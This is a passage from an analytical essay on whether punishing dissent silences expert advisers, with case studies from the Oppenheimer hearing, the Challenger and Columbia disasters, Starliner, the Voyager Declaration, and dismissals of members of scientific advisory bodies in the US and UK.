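Smyth thought his colleagues were asking the wrong question. To him, a security risk was someone who might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. For much of the previous 11 years, investigators had followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and listened to his calls, and they found no sign that he ever gave a secret away. Smyth called the Chevalier story inexcusable but found nothing like it in the years since.

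Murray (1954), in his own opinion in the same collection, drew the sharpest line between dissent and misconduct. He wrote that Oppenheimer had been wrong about the hydrogen bomb on technical and political grounds, but that it would be dangerous to treat errors of judgement as evidence of disloyalty. He also thought Oppenheimer had been right to raise moral doubts if he had them, since the government could command a citizen's service but "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm". Yet Murray was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. He defined loyalty, for people with access to atomic secrets, as exact obedience to security rules, and Oppenheimer had kept up forbidden friendships and misled security officers. A rule like Murray's protects dissenters only if officials enforce the security rules equally against people who share the officials' views.

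The board's decision was at least partly retaliation. Gray and Morgan listed the hydrogen bomb among their reasons, and they objected partly to views that Oppenheimer had expressed and then failed to retract. It is less clear whether the commission's decision was retaliation. The commission had cleared him in 1947, before his advice on the hydrogen bomb, which suggests that the advice made the difference. But Eisenhower had also tightened the security standard in April 1953, McCarthy was threatening to investigate, and the hearing had produced sworn admissions that the earlier commission never had. General Leslie Groves, who had picked Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos, testified that under his reading of the law he would not clear him now. A supporter of the hydrogen bomb with the same past might also have lost his clearance, although Strauss would have had less reason to pursue him.

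### What scientists feared

Newspapers carried the board's findings at the start of June, almost four weeks before the commission rejected Oppenheimer's conduct on the hydrogen bomb as a ground for denying him clearance. Scientists therefore formed their first view of the case from a document that faulted him for lacking enthusiasm for the bomb. Most of their public statements addressed this charge, according to the *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which is concerned with the public effects of science.

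On 12 June, the council of the American Physical Society warned that if an adviser must fear that his advice will count against him once it becomes unpopular, he may be tempted to make it "politically safe rather than technically valid". The council expected this self-censorship from people who had only watched the case. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) reproduces two statements that the council drafted in advance, one in case Oppenheimer won and one in case he lost. Much of the published text came from the second draft, so the council was predicting the effects of such a decision and had not yet seen anyone's advice change.

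Fred Ribe, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a petition to Eisenhower and the commissioners warning that the decision would make it "increasingly difficult to obtain adequate scientific talent in our defense laboratories". Jaeggli reports that Ribe collected 282 signatures within a day and that the total reached 494, including more than 80% of the Theoretical Division. Over half of the laboratory's scientific staff signed. Another 214 scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the commission. The federation's chapter at the University of Illinois warned that physicists willing to work for the government might soon face charges of having associated with Oppenheimer.

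Strauss tried to reassure the laboratory by writing that no government scientist should slant advice for fear that it would be unpopular, and that the commission did not want "yes men". A New Mexico newspaper reported that the scientists found this letter "less than candid", and when Strauss visited, they told him that the hearing had created a "very grave morale problem". The letter was weak evidence of what Strauss wanted, because he could have written it even if he did want yes men. The federation asked for changes to the rules rather than reassurance. In July it gave Strauss two statements on personnel security, which *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* (Aftergood, 2006) describes as proposals to protect the rights of current and prospective employees.

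In November 1954 the geneticist George Beadle wrote that the harm to government laboratories would probably never be fully known. He wondered how many scientists who might have joined them would now go elsewhere. He was sure that some very able people had already refused to advise the Atomic Energy Commission because they objected to a full security investigation for advising on subjects such as general genetics, where nothing was secret. He did not attribute their refusals to fear. The refusals changed who gave advice, but the clearance rules could have caused them even without the hearing.

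### The shunning of Edward Teller

Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer to be loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He said that if the question was one of wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant the clearance. Many of Teller's former colleagues punished him for this testimony by shunning him. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, recalled that the hatred there was intense.

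Robb had predicted this sort of pressure. He refused to name his witnesses to the defence in advance, arguing that within 24 hours friends and colleagues would be telling any scientist on the list what to say. The refusal also helped Robb by making it harder for Garrison to prepare, but the treatment of Teller suggests that his worry was reasonable.

Colleagues could publicly shun Teller, though they could not take away his clearance. A Los Alamos physicist who thought the board was right had an obvious reason to keep quiet in June 1954, and perhaps a reason to sign Ribe's petition. The federation reported that of 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife, 30 said he was not a security risk and five said he was. Reluctance to testify against a popular colleague may explain some of that imbalance, although the defence had called most of the witnesses. An adviser on weapons now had to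 consider how his opinions would look both to officials who valued enthusiasm and to scientists who valued solidarity.

### Did later advice get worse?

The petitioners' prediction about recruitment would be the easiest to check, using figures on job offers, refusals and resignations at the weapons laboratories before and after 1954, preferably alongside figures for laboratories that did no secret work. Neither Jaeggli nor Phippen (2023), in *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, gives such figures, though both describe the petition and its warning. The board had claimed just as confidently that Oppenheimer's opposition hurt recruitment for the hydrogen bomb, and it gave no figures either.

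The government lost Oppenheimer as an adviser, and he withdrew from public life. Witnesses at the hearing disagreed about how much that loss would matter. Walter Whitman, a member of the General Advisory Committee since 1950, testified that Oppenheimer had argued more productively than anyone else for a wide range of atomic weapons, including some for air defence. Teller said the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committees could go fishing without slowing down the people who did the work.

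Other advisers kept attending the General Advisory Committee's meetings. All but one member, who was abroad, attended the meeting of 27 to 29 May 1954, the committee told Strauss (General Advisory Committee, 1954). Two weeks after the commission's decision, all but one attended a four-day meeting in Los Alamos and Albuquerque, according to the committee's July report (General Advisory Committee, 1954). This attendance rules out a boycott, but it doesn't show whether any members had become more careful about what they said.

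Open protest did not end Ribe's career either, and he later led the Los Alamos division that worked on controlled fusion. Staff who watched him may have concluded that they could safely defend a colleague, but they would have learned little from his case about the risk of opposing a weapon the government wanted.

The best reason to doubt that the hearing silenced scientists for long is the advice Eisenhower received a few years later. In 1957 he created the President's Science Advisory Committee, and the following year it advised him that ending nuclear tests would be to the country's advantage. Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a test ban, so the president was again hearing advice from scientists that Strauss did not like. Rabi and Hans Bethe, two of Oppenheimer's most prominent defenders, both served on the committee. Their standing gave them more protection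 than most advisers had, and they now had direct access to a president who wanted to hear from them. A junior physicist with a similar view and a left-wing past might still have kept quiet.

Historians have tended to see deeper damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* quotes Priscilla McMillan, who wrote that the hearing "undermined respect for independent scientific thinking" when the country badly needed it. The hearing may have led officials to treat scientists with less respect, whether or not it made the scientists less candid. Testing whether they became less candid would require their private letters and diaries from before and after June 1954.

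Even a clear drop in candor would be hard to attribute to this hearing, because Eisenhower's stricter security order and McCarthy's investigations were frightening government employees at the same time. According to Beadle, the Public Health Service had begun checking FBI files on scientists who sought grants for unclassified research. A biologist who became cautious in 1954 could have been reacting to any of these. The surviving statements are good evidence that many scientists expected dissent to become more dangerous, but weak evidence of what those scientists later told the government.

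### The 2022 order

In April 2022 Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, and eight of his predecessors asked the Energy Department, the commission's successor, to nullify the 1954 decision. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated it that December. She said that more evidence had emerged over the years that the process was biased and unfair, and that the evidence of Oppenheimer's loyalty had grown stronger.

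The scientists who protested in 1954 did not know about much of the unfairness. Strauss chose the board members, who spent a week before the hearing studying the government's files with Robb but without Oppenheimer's lawyers. Robb received a security clearance in eight days. Garrison at first decided not to seek one, and when he requested one for a member of his team in late March, Nichols told him there was not enough time. Robb could therefore surprise witnesses with documents the defence had never seen, some of which officials declassified on the spot. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. By McMillan's count, its liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports in the first half of 1954 to Robb or to Strauss, who then voted on the outcome.

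Granholm concluded that the commission had "failed to follow its own rules" and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She did not address the merits of the case, so she did not decide whether Oppenheimer had lost his clearance because of his advice.

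## Did fear silence the engineers before the Challenger and Columbia disasters?

The scientists who defended Oppenheimer predicted that advisers would start to hold back, but they left little evidence that anyone did. We have far more evidence from the two space shuttle disasters, which killed seven people each. After Challenger broke up in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, investigators questioned the engineers and managers and collected their memos and emails. We can compare much of what the engineers believed with what they told the people in charge. The Challenger engineers objected, but their managers overruled them. Some engineers did hold back before the Columbia disaster, but nobody has shown that an earlier punishment was the reason.

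### The night before Challenger's launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. At ignition the metal parts of a joint moved slightly apart, and the rings had to close the gap within a fraction of a second. Six months before the Challenger disaster, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer working on the problem, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026).

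On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida, which the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs from testimony. Their main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F, the coldest on any flight. Escaping gas had blackened the grease between the rings, along an arc of 80 degrees on one booster and 110 degrees on the other. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with cold, stiff rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that the first ring would seal too late, when the second could no longer be relied on as a backup.

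But gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much worse damage, which he had inspected himself. When someone asked him to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, backed him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the limit might force NASA to wait until April to launch.

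Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's discussion lasted about thirty. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers and Boisjoly showed them his photographs, but each stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When Kilminster read the recommendation to NASA, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

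Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, because a storm might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level and already resolved.

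| Official | What he heard before the launch | What he said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy, Marshall engineering | Thiokol's first recommendation, then its reversal with no dissent | He would not have recommended launching had he known how many engineers were opposed |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, but everyone now agreed | He would have objected |
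| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing | He would not have launched below 53°F |
| Aldrich, and Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing | They had not known of the objections |

A firm "no" from Thiokol would probably have stopped the launch, because Hardy had promised during the call not to overrule the company. That promise is better evidence than these men's claims after the disaster that they would have stopped the launch, which were easy to make in hindsight.

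### Was anyone afraid to object?

Fear did not stop Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald from objecting. About ten engineers took part in Thiokol's private discussion. Boisjoly recalled in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that, apart from him and Thompson, the only engineers who spoke were Brian Russell and Robert Ebeling, and that they said just a few sentences. Mason later interpreted the silence of the rest as support for the launch, while Boisjoly thought they had lacked conviction or courage. According to the Online Ethics Center, Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon, said on television ten years later that he should have done more. These accounts don't show whether the quiet engineers feared for their jobs, deferred to their superiors or had been persuaded.

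Boisjoly didn't speak up either when Kilminster read out the new recommendation. He told the commission that he had had his say, that managers were entitled to decide, and that there was no point in doing more. His silence came more from a sense of futility than from fear, but the result was the same for Hardy, who heard no objection from people who still objected.

The managers had a more obvious reason to worry about NASA's reaction, since NASA was their customer. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Hardy's and Mulloy's comments had made much difference to him, but Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. NASA's officials had made their opinion plain, and within an hour the company's advice agreed with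 it. Prendergast's description of yes-men, who learn what the boss thinks and shade their reports towards it, fits Thiokol's managers better than its engineers.

Lund also testified that contractors normally had to convince NASA that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol found itself trying to prove that it would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of Challenger's did not. An engineer with incomplete data can speak freely under that rule and still lose the argument.

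### What happened to the engineers who testified

In February 1986, McDonald sat at the back of a commission hearing and heard NASA and Thiokol play down the debate. The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* describes how he raised his hand from "the cheap seats", got no response, and walked down to the commissioners' table to tell them that the engineers had recommended against the launch. Boisjoly later gave the commission a packet of his memos, which annoyed Thiokol's lawyer.

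Boisjoly wrote that until he testified, his supervisors often gave him complete freedom to prepare and present his own material to NASA. From mid-March the company kept him away from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint, while telling him how important he was to the redesign. Other people presented his designs, sometimes after changing them without his knowledge. On 1 May Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace group, rebuked him for airing the company's dirty laundry. Garrison told the engineers to keep telling the truth, but to think first about the best way to state it.

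The next day the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked McDonald and Boisjoly about their current jobs. Both said that the company had moved them to posts without contact with NASA, and that they saw this as punishment. The commission published the testimony, and Congress reacted within days. More than 30 Democratic senators protested in a letter, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. In the House, Edward Markey introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts, according to Michigan Public's obituary of McDonald (2021). The Congressional Record's index entry *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) describes the proposed ban as temporary and dates the first remarks on it to 14 May.

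Garrison told two senators that the company had not meant the transfers as punishment and that NASA had nothing to do with them. But his chairman, Charles Locke, had told the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission had reported, because the company paid people to work and "not to wander around the country gossiping". Locke's remark, Garrison's rebuke and the timing of the transfers are together strong evidence of retaliation.

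The company gave both men their positions back, but Boisjoly called the restoration superficial. He wrote that McDonald did not really lead the redesign, though the press release implied he did, and that some people who had kept silent received promotions. Some colleagues thought the two men's testimony was damaging the company. In July 1986 Boisjoly stopped going to work because he could no longer stand the hostility, and he later went on long-term disability pay at 60% of his salary. This is his own account, and he had reason to be bitter, but the chairman's published remark and the senators' reaction support the main part of it.

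Thiokol's retaliation against Boisjoly cannot explain the launch decision, because it came after the disaster. The company punished him for repeating to investigators the objections it had tolerated internally for months. Other Thiokol engineers might have learned that they could dissent safely in private but not in public testimony, or that Congress would step in for people who testified, but nobody surveyed them to find out.

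### Vaughan's rival explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damage to the seals through a series of reasonable-looking steps. She called this process, which requires neither fear nor wrongdoing, the "normalization of deviance". The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, found that the joint still had a margin of safety, and cleared the next flight. They then came to expect that level of damage. Similar damage on a later flight seemed to confirm their analysis, and slightly worse damage required only a small extension of it.

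Much of the testimony fits this account. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that one flight review had discussed the erosion of the rings in some detail. Later reviews referred back to that discussion, then noted only that erosion had occurred again and was not of concern. The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. After worse damage in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The engineers also took part in accepting the erosion. Boisjoly's first chart that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington that gave the rationale for continuing to fly.

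On this reading, the engineers lost the argument because they could not meet a standard of evidence that they had accepted themselves. For years they had justified flights with measurements and margins, but now they were asking NASA to stop because of blackened grease and a judgement about how cold affected the rubber. The managers used numbers to argue that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and they reasoned that the second would seal if the first failed.

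Vaughan's account explains the years before the Challenger launch better than it explains the night of 27 January 1986. By that night the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal, and they said so. Lund's testimony that the burden of proof had "switched" describes a break with established practice. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, a motive that Vaughan's explanation does not require.

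Boisjoly accused managers at both Thiokol and NASA of telling half-truths about the joint's history, and the Rogers Commission found that NASA "minimized" the problems in briefings as they grew. The managers may have been concealing the problems, or they may have sincerely considered them routine, as Vaughan described, and so seen no reason to report them to their superiors. The commission thought that neither Thiokol's managers nor those at Mulloy's level of NASA believed the risk was critical. If that is right, some of the misleading advice that reached the top was honest, and protecting dissenters from punishment would not have corrected it.

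### The pictures of Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during the ascent. Engineers could see the strike on film but not the damage. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. The investigators' account, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, lists this as the first of three requests for pictures, along with at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

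Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center, was on the team NASA appointed to assess the strike. Four days into the flight, he asked by email whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, but got no answer, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The next day he wrote to colleagues pressing for pictures.

Linda Ham, who led Columbia's mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures of the shuttle and spent a day trying to find out who. When she couldn't, she dropped the request, and she never raised it at her team's meetings. According to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), she told reporters that she learned who had wanted the pictures, and why, only weeks after the disaster. NASA reassigned her that year.

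In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, a set of slides archived by NASA, Rocha (2011) wrote that the requests had followed different paths and that programme managers had shut down all of them. By his account, rumours spread about the reason. Without a view of the wing, his team could not model the damage properly, and the engineers didn't know whether to drop their concerns or carry on as best they could.

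The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers assessing the debris strike needed images of the shuttle to judge the damage, but first had to show that the images were necessary. As before the Challenger launch in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Rocha then drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that having raised the matter with his own manager, he would defer to the managers' judgement. The draft is unusually good evidence of self-censorship because it is a record from the time of what he was unwilling to tell the people above him. They had already received the request, but he did not tell them how strongly he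 believed they were wrong.

Other members of the team came closer to describing fear when they told the board they thought their peers and managers might single them out for ridicule if they raised contrary views about the mission's safety. The board also blamed managers for announcing their conclusions before the analysis was finished and for caring more about rank and procedure than about what the engineers knew. Ridicule is a penalty, but a much milder one than losing a job, and the engineers were describing what they expected, not something they had seen happen to a colleague.

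Nothing in this record links the Columbia engineers' silence to the treatment of Boisjoly and McDonald. Seventeen years had passed, and the two men had worked for a contractor in Utah, while Rocha was a NASA employee in Texas. Rocha attributed his silence to the chain of command. An engineer who remembered 1986 could as easily have been encouraged by it, since Congress had sided with the dissenters. The strong similarities the board saw between the two disasters were in NASA's organisation and habits. Vaughan helped to write the chapter that made this comparison, so it is not independent support for her theory.

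### NASA's 2004 culture survey

After Columbia, NASA hired the consultancy Behavioral Science Technology (BST) to measure its culture and help change it. BST surveyed about 40 percent of the agency's 19,000 staff, SpaceDaily reported. Staff rated NASA in categories that included procedural justice, meaning how fairly they thought it made decisions, according to AIP. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) gives results for each NASA centre and tests for response bias, which arises if people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

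CBS News' *NASA Workers Afraid To Speak Up* quotes the firm's conclusion that "open communication is not yet the norm" and that staff did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. The headline overstates the finding, because people can be uncomfortable raising a concern without being afraid.

NASA's summary noted that the survey answers varied little between locations or programmes. If engineers had gone quiet mainly because they saw managers brush Rocha's team aside, the scores should have been worst at Johnson, where he worked. The even results suggest a habit common to the whole agency, although they could also reflect the fact that everyone at NASA had read about Columbia by 2004. Because the survey came a year after the disaster, it can't show whether staff were more willing to speak before it.

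BST later reported "solid, measurable progress" in a follow-up survey, according to SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*. NASA was paying the firm to bring about that progress, so its assessment deserves some caution.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing over whether the crew could safely return in it. During the debate NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence", as The Space Review reported. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

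In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's report on the flight, which it put in its most serious class of mishap, along with Challenger and Columbia. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, says the investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, for the part on organisation. Some said they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One said opposing the managers felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and another remembered yelling in meetings.

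Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the report's most direct passage on dissent. The investigators wrote that managers seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, and that this impression "created organizational silence". One interviewee recalled people asking "Why bother?", since the man in charge had already settled on the direction he wanted. Roberto, who studied the Columbia disaster with two colleagues, recognised the pattern. It also resembles Boisjoly's explanation for falling silent in 1986. The Starliner witnesses complained that colleagues were hostile and that objecting was futile, but the passages that Roberto and The Space Review quote don't mention anyone losing a post for objecting.

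Vaughan's account also fits the years before this flight. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed tests. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said investigators had often stopped before finding the cause, applied a fix or accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then flew a crew without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

The outcome differed from 1986 and 2003 partly because the disagreement went on for weeks and reached people outside the programme. NASA's technical authorities felt that managers were ignoring them, and more senior people had to intervene to get more data analysed before the decision. Discussion improved after Boeing replaced some key people on its team. The doubters had more time than Thiokol's engineers, who had only a few hours, and the crew had a second way home.

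### The Voyager Declaration

Fear of punishment is much more explicit in the Voyager Declaration, a letter that NASA employees sent to the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, on 21 July 2025. According to Eos, they protested against budget cuts, cancelled missions and staff losses, and accused NASA's leaders of putting "political momentum" ahead of human safety. Stand Up for Science, which organised the letter, presented it in its *Statement of Solidarity and Support* (2025) as a formal dissent under NASA's procedures. Only part of the letter is technical dissent in the sense used here, because many of the objections are about how much the government should spend and on what.

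Of the 287 people who signed the letter, 156 (54%) did so anonymously, which Jezebel's *'Catastrophic Impacts'* attributed to fear of retribution. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency had just put more than 100 staff on leave for signing a similar letter, Scientific American (2025) reported, though the director of the National Institutes of Health had responded to his own staff's letter by promising to foster respectful dissent.

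The sequence fits a chilling effect better than anything in the Challenger or Columbia record, since people at one agency had seen a penalty at another and then signed anonymously. But some of them might have stayed anonymous anyway, because the administration was already cutting jobs at NASA. To separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the job cuts, a researcher would need to know how many would have signed openly before the suspensions. The list also leaves out employees who agreed with the letter but were too worried to sign it even anonymously.

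## What happens to an advisory body after its members are dismissed?

Researchers can compare an advisory body's advice before and after a penalty, which they cannot do with the Voyager letter. Officials have also imposed penalties ranging from dismissing one person to closing the whole body.

| Body | What officials did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US National Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Forced out the director | Scientists protested and he returned |
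| US President's Science Advisory Committee, 1973 | Abolished it | The president had no such panel |
| UK Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, 2009 | Dismissed the chairman | Several members resigned and the council carried on |
| US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, 2025 | Removed all 17 members | New members changed the advice until a court blocked most of them |

### The battery additive

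In the early 1950s a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold AD-X2, an additive supposed to prolong the life of car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory for measurement and testing, tested it three times and found it worthless each time, Time reported. In late March 1953 Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new Secretary of Commerce, forced out the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin. Weeks said the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" about AD-X2, and hinted that it was unfriendly to small business. He was criticizing the quality of the bureau's work, but the only work he singled out was a result that a businessman disliked.

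On 3 April, employees arriving at the bureau found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. The outgoing president of the American Physical Society telephoned his successor, Enrico Fermi, and told him the dismissal looked blatantly political, according to Distillations. The historian Joseph Martin found in *Science under Fire* (2025) that more than 12 organisations publicly condemned the dismissal. Astin made his own case in a speech to about 500 physicists on 1 May, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

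The administration reinstated Astin pending a review. By autumn he was "securely back in post", according to American Quarterly's *Beyond The Page*, and he remained director until 1969 (Schooley, *Allen V. Astin*). The bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's centre for testing AI models.

It is harder to tell whether the bureau's advice changed. NIST's official history, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, discusses AD-X2 alongside another dispute over a product test and attributes the trouble in both cases to publishing the results in a form the general public could read. A cautious laboratory could have avoided a third dispute by running the same tests and publishing fewer of the results. Astin's long tenure doesn't rule this out. To find out, a historian would have to count the unfavourable results the bureau published before and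 after 1953, along with the products it declined to test.

### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

The committee that Eisenhower created in 1957 grew to include specialised panels that drew on several hundred scientists. In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote that its main purpose, like that of the president's science adviser and his staff, was to give the president and the Budget Bureau independent advice. Federal agencies sometimes sent the White House recommendations that served their own interests, and the scientists could act as a counterweight.

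Some of these scientists clashed with the White House over two programmes. One was a supersonic airliner, which the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force wanted the government to fund. An early assessment had found no economic justification for it, but its backers saw it as the inevitable next advance and feared that Soviet or Anglo-French aircraft would dominate the market. The other was Safeguard, a missile defence system that President Nixon asked for money to build in early 1969. Current and former committee members and consultants criticised both programmes in public, saying they spoke as private citizens.

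Advisers sometimes had a good reason to go public. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, had cited a report by an expert panel, the O'Neill committee, as support for Safeguard. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that Sidney Drell, a member of the panel, objected that Foster had credited it with recommendations it never made. If an official misreports confidential advice, the advisers can let the error stand, or contradict him in public and look disloyal.

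Nixon abolished the committee and the science adviser's office in early 1973, officially as part of a plan to streamline the president's staff. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, took over some of the adviser's duties. In his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002), Stever wrote that the members' public opposition was "certainly" an immediate reason for the abolition. He was well placed to know, although he was writing almost thirty years later and his wording allows for other reasons. He also described the critics as "ostensibly" private citizens, which suggests some sympathy with the White House's irritation.

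Nobody can say whether the members became more guarded after 1973, because the committee gave no more advice. The president lost an independent check on the agencies' recommendations. Stever now had to advise the White House while running an agency of his own, and the other agencies could send in their recommendations with less risk that an outside physicist would pick out their flaws. By August 1974 leading scientists were pressing the new president, Gerald Ford, for a replacement, and Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976. The same law provided for a President's Committee on Science and Technology, but a reorganisation plan abolished it in February 1978 and transferred its functions to the president, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Abolition of President's Committee on Science and Technology*.

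### The dismissal of David Nutt

British law sorts illegal drugs into classes with different penalties, and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on where each drug belongs. In 2008 the government moved cannabis to a stricter class against the council's advice. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, accused ministers of "devaluing and distorting" the evidence (Media Awareness Project, *Chief Drug Adviser Sacked Over Cannabis Stance*, 2009). Home Secretary Jacqui Smith reprimanded him for his remarks. He then said in a lecture at King's College London that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, 2009). He also ranked cannabis and ecstasy as less dangerous than alcohol.

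Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009, saying he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice. According to an article that CannabisNI reposted, the lecture took place in July, and Nutt's comments came to light only when the college published a briefing based on it in late October. Ministers already knew what he thought of cannabis, since the council had told them before they changed the law, so only the publicity was new in October. The BMJ editorial *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers* gave much the same account of the cause, which was that a minister had rejected an expert's recommendations and the expert went on disagreeing in public.

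The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009) reported that Les King, a chemist, was the first to resign from the council, and that he said Johnson had denied Nutt his right to free speech. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that within a week two of the 30 remaining members had gone and the other 28 had arranged a meeting to decide what to do. Three more resigned after that meeting. Those who resigned had careers elsewhere, so they lost little by leaving, while each departure brought the minister another day of bad headlines. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore, quoted by the Science Media Centre, feared that the dismissal would discourage potential advisers from offering their time. Like the petitioners of 1954, he was making a prediction without a count of refusals to support it.

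The government ordered an inquiry into how the council worked and promised to consult on new principles for its dealings with advisers. BMJ's *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* described some of Britain's most eminent scientists as "at loggerheads" with the government over the draft principles. The final version, the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, appeared in March 2010. It recognises advisers' academic freedom and lets them publish their research and speak to the press, provided they make clear in what capacity they speak. Ministers should explain their reasons when they decide against scientific advice. Nutt's lecture would have been easier to defend under these terms, but the principles are not a statute and do not stop a minister from announcing that he has lost confidence in an adviser.

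The council was still willing to disagree with ministers three years after Nutt left. In January 2013 it advised against banning khat, a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, and Theresa May, then Home Secretary, banned it anyway. But by then a different party led the government and some of the council's members had changed, so the advice is weak evidence of how freely members spoke in the first months after he left, when a chilling effect would have been strongest.

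### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on which vaccines Americans should get and when. By law, insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient, and the committee decides which vaccines a federal programme for poorer children will supply.

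On 27 May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID vaccine to pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting the agency's vaccine advisory committee. The committee was due to discuss COVID vaccines at a meeting on 25 June. On 9 June Kennedy removed all 17 members, though no single statement had provoked the removal. They had not yet responded to his order as a committee, so he may have been acting against advice he expected as much as advice they had given.

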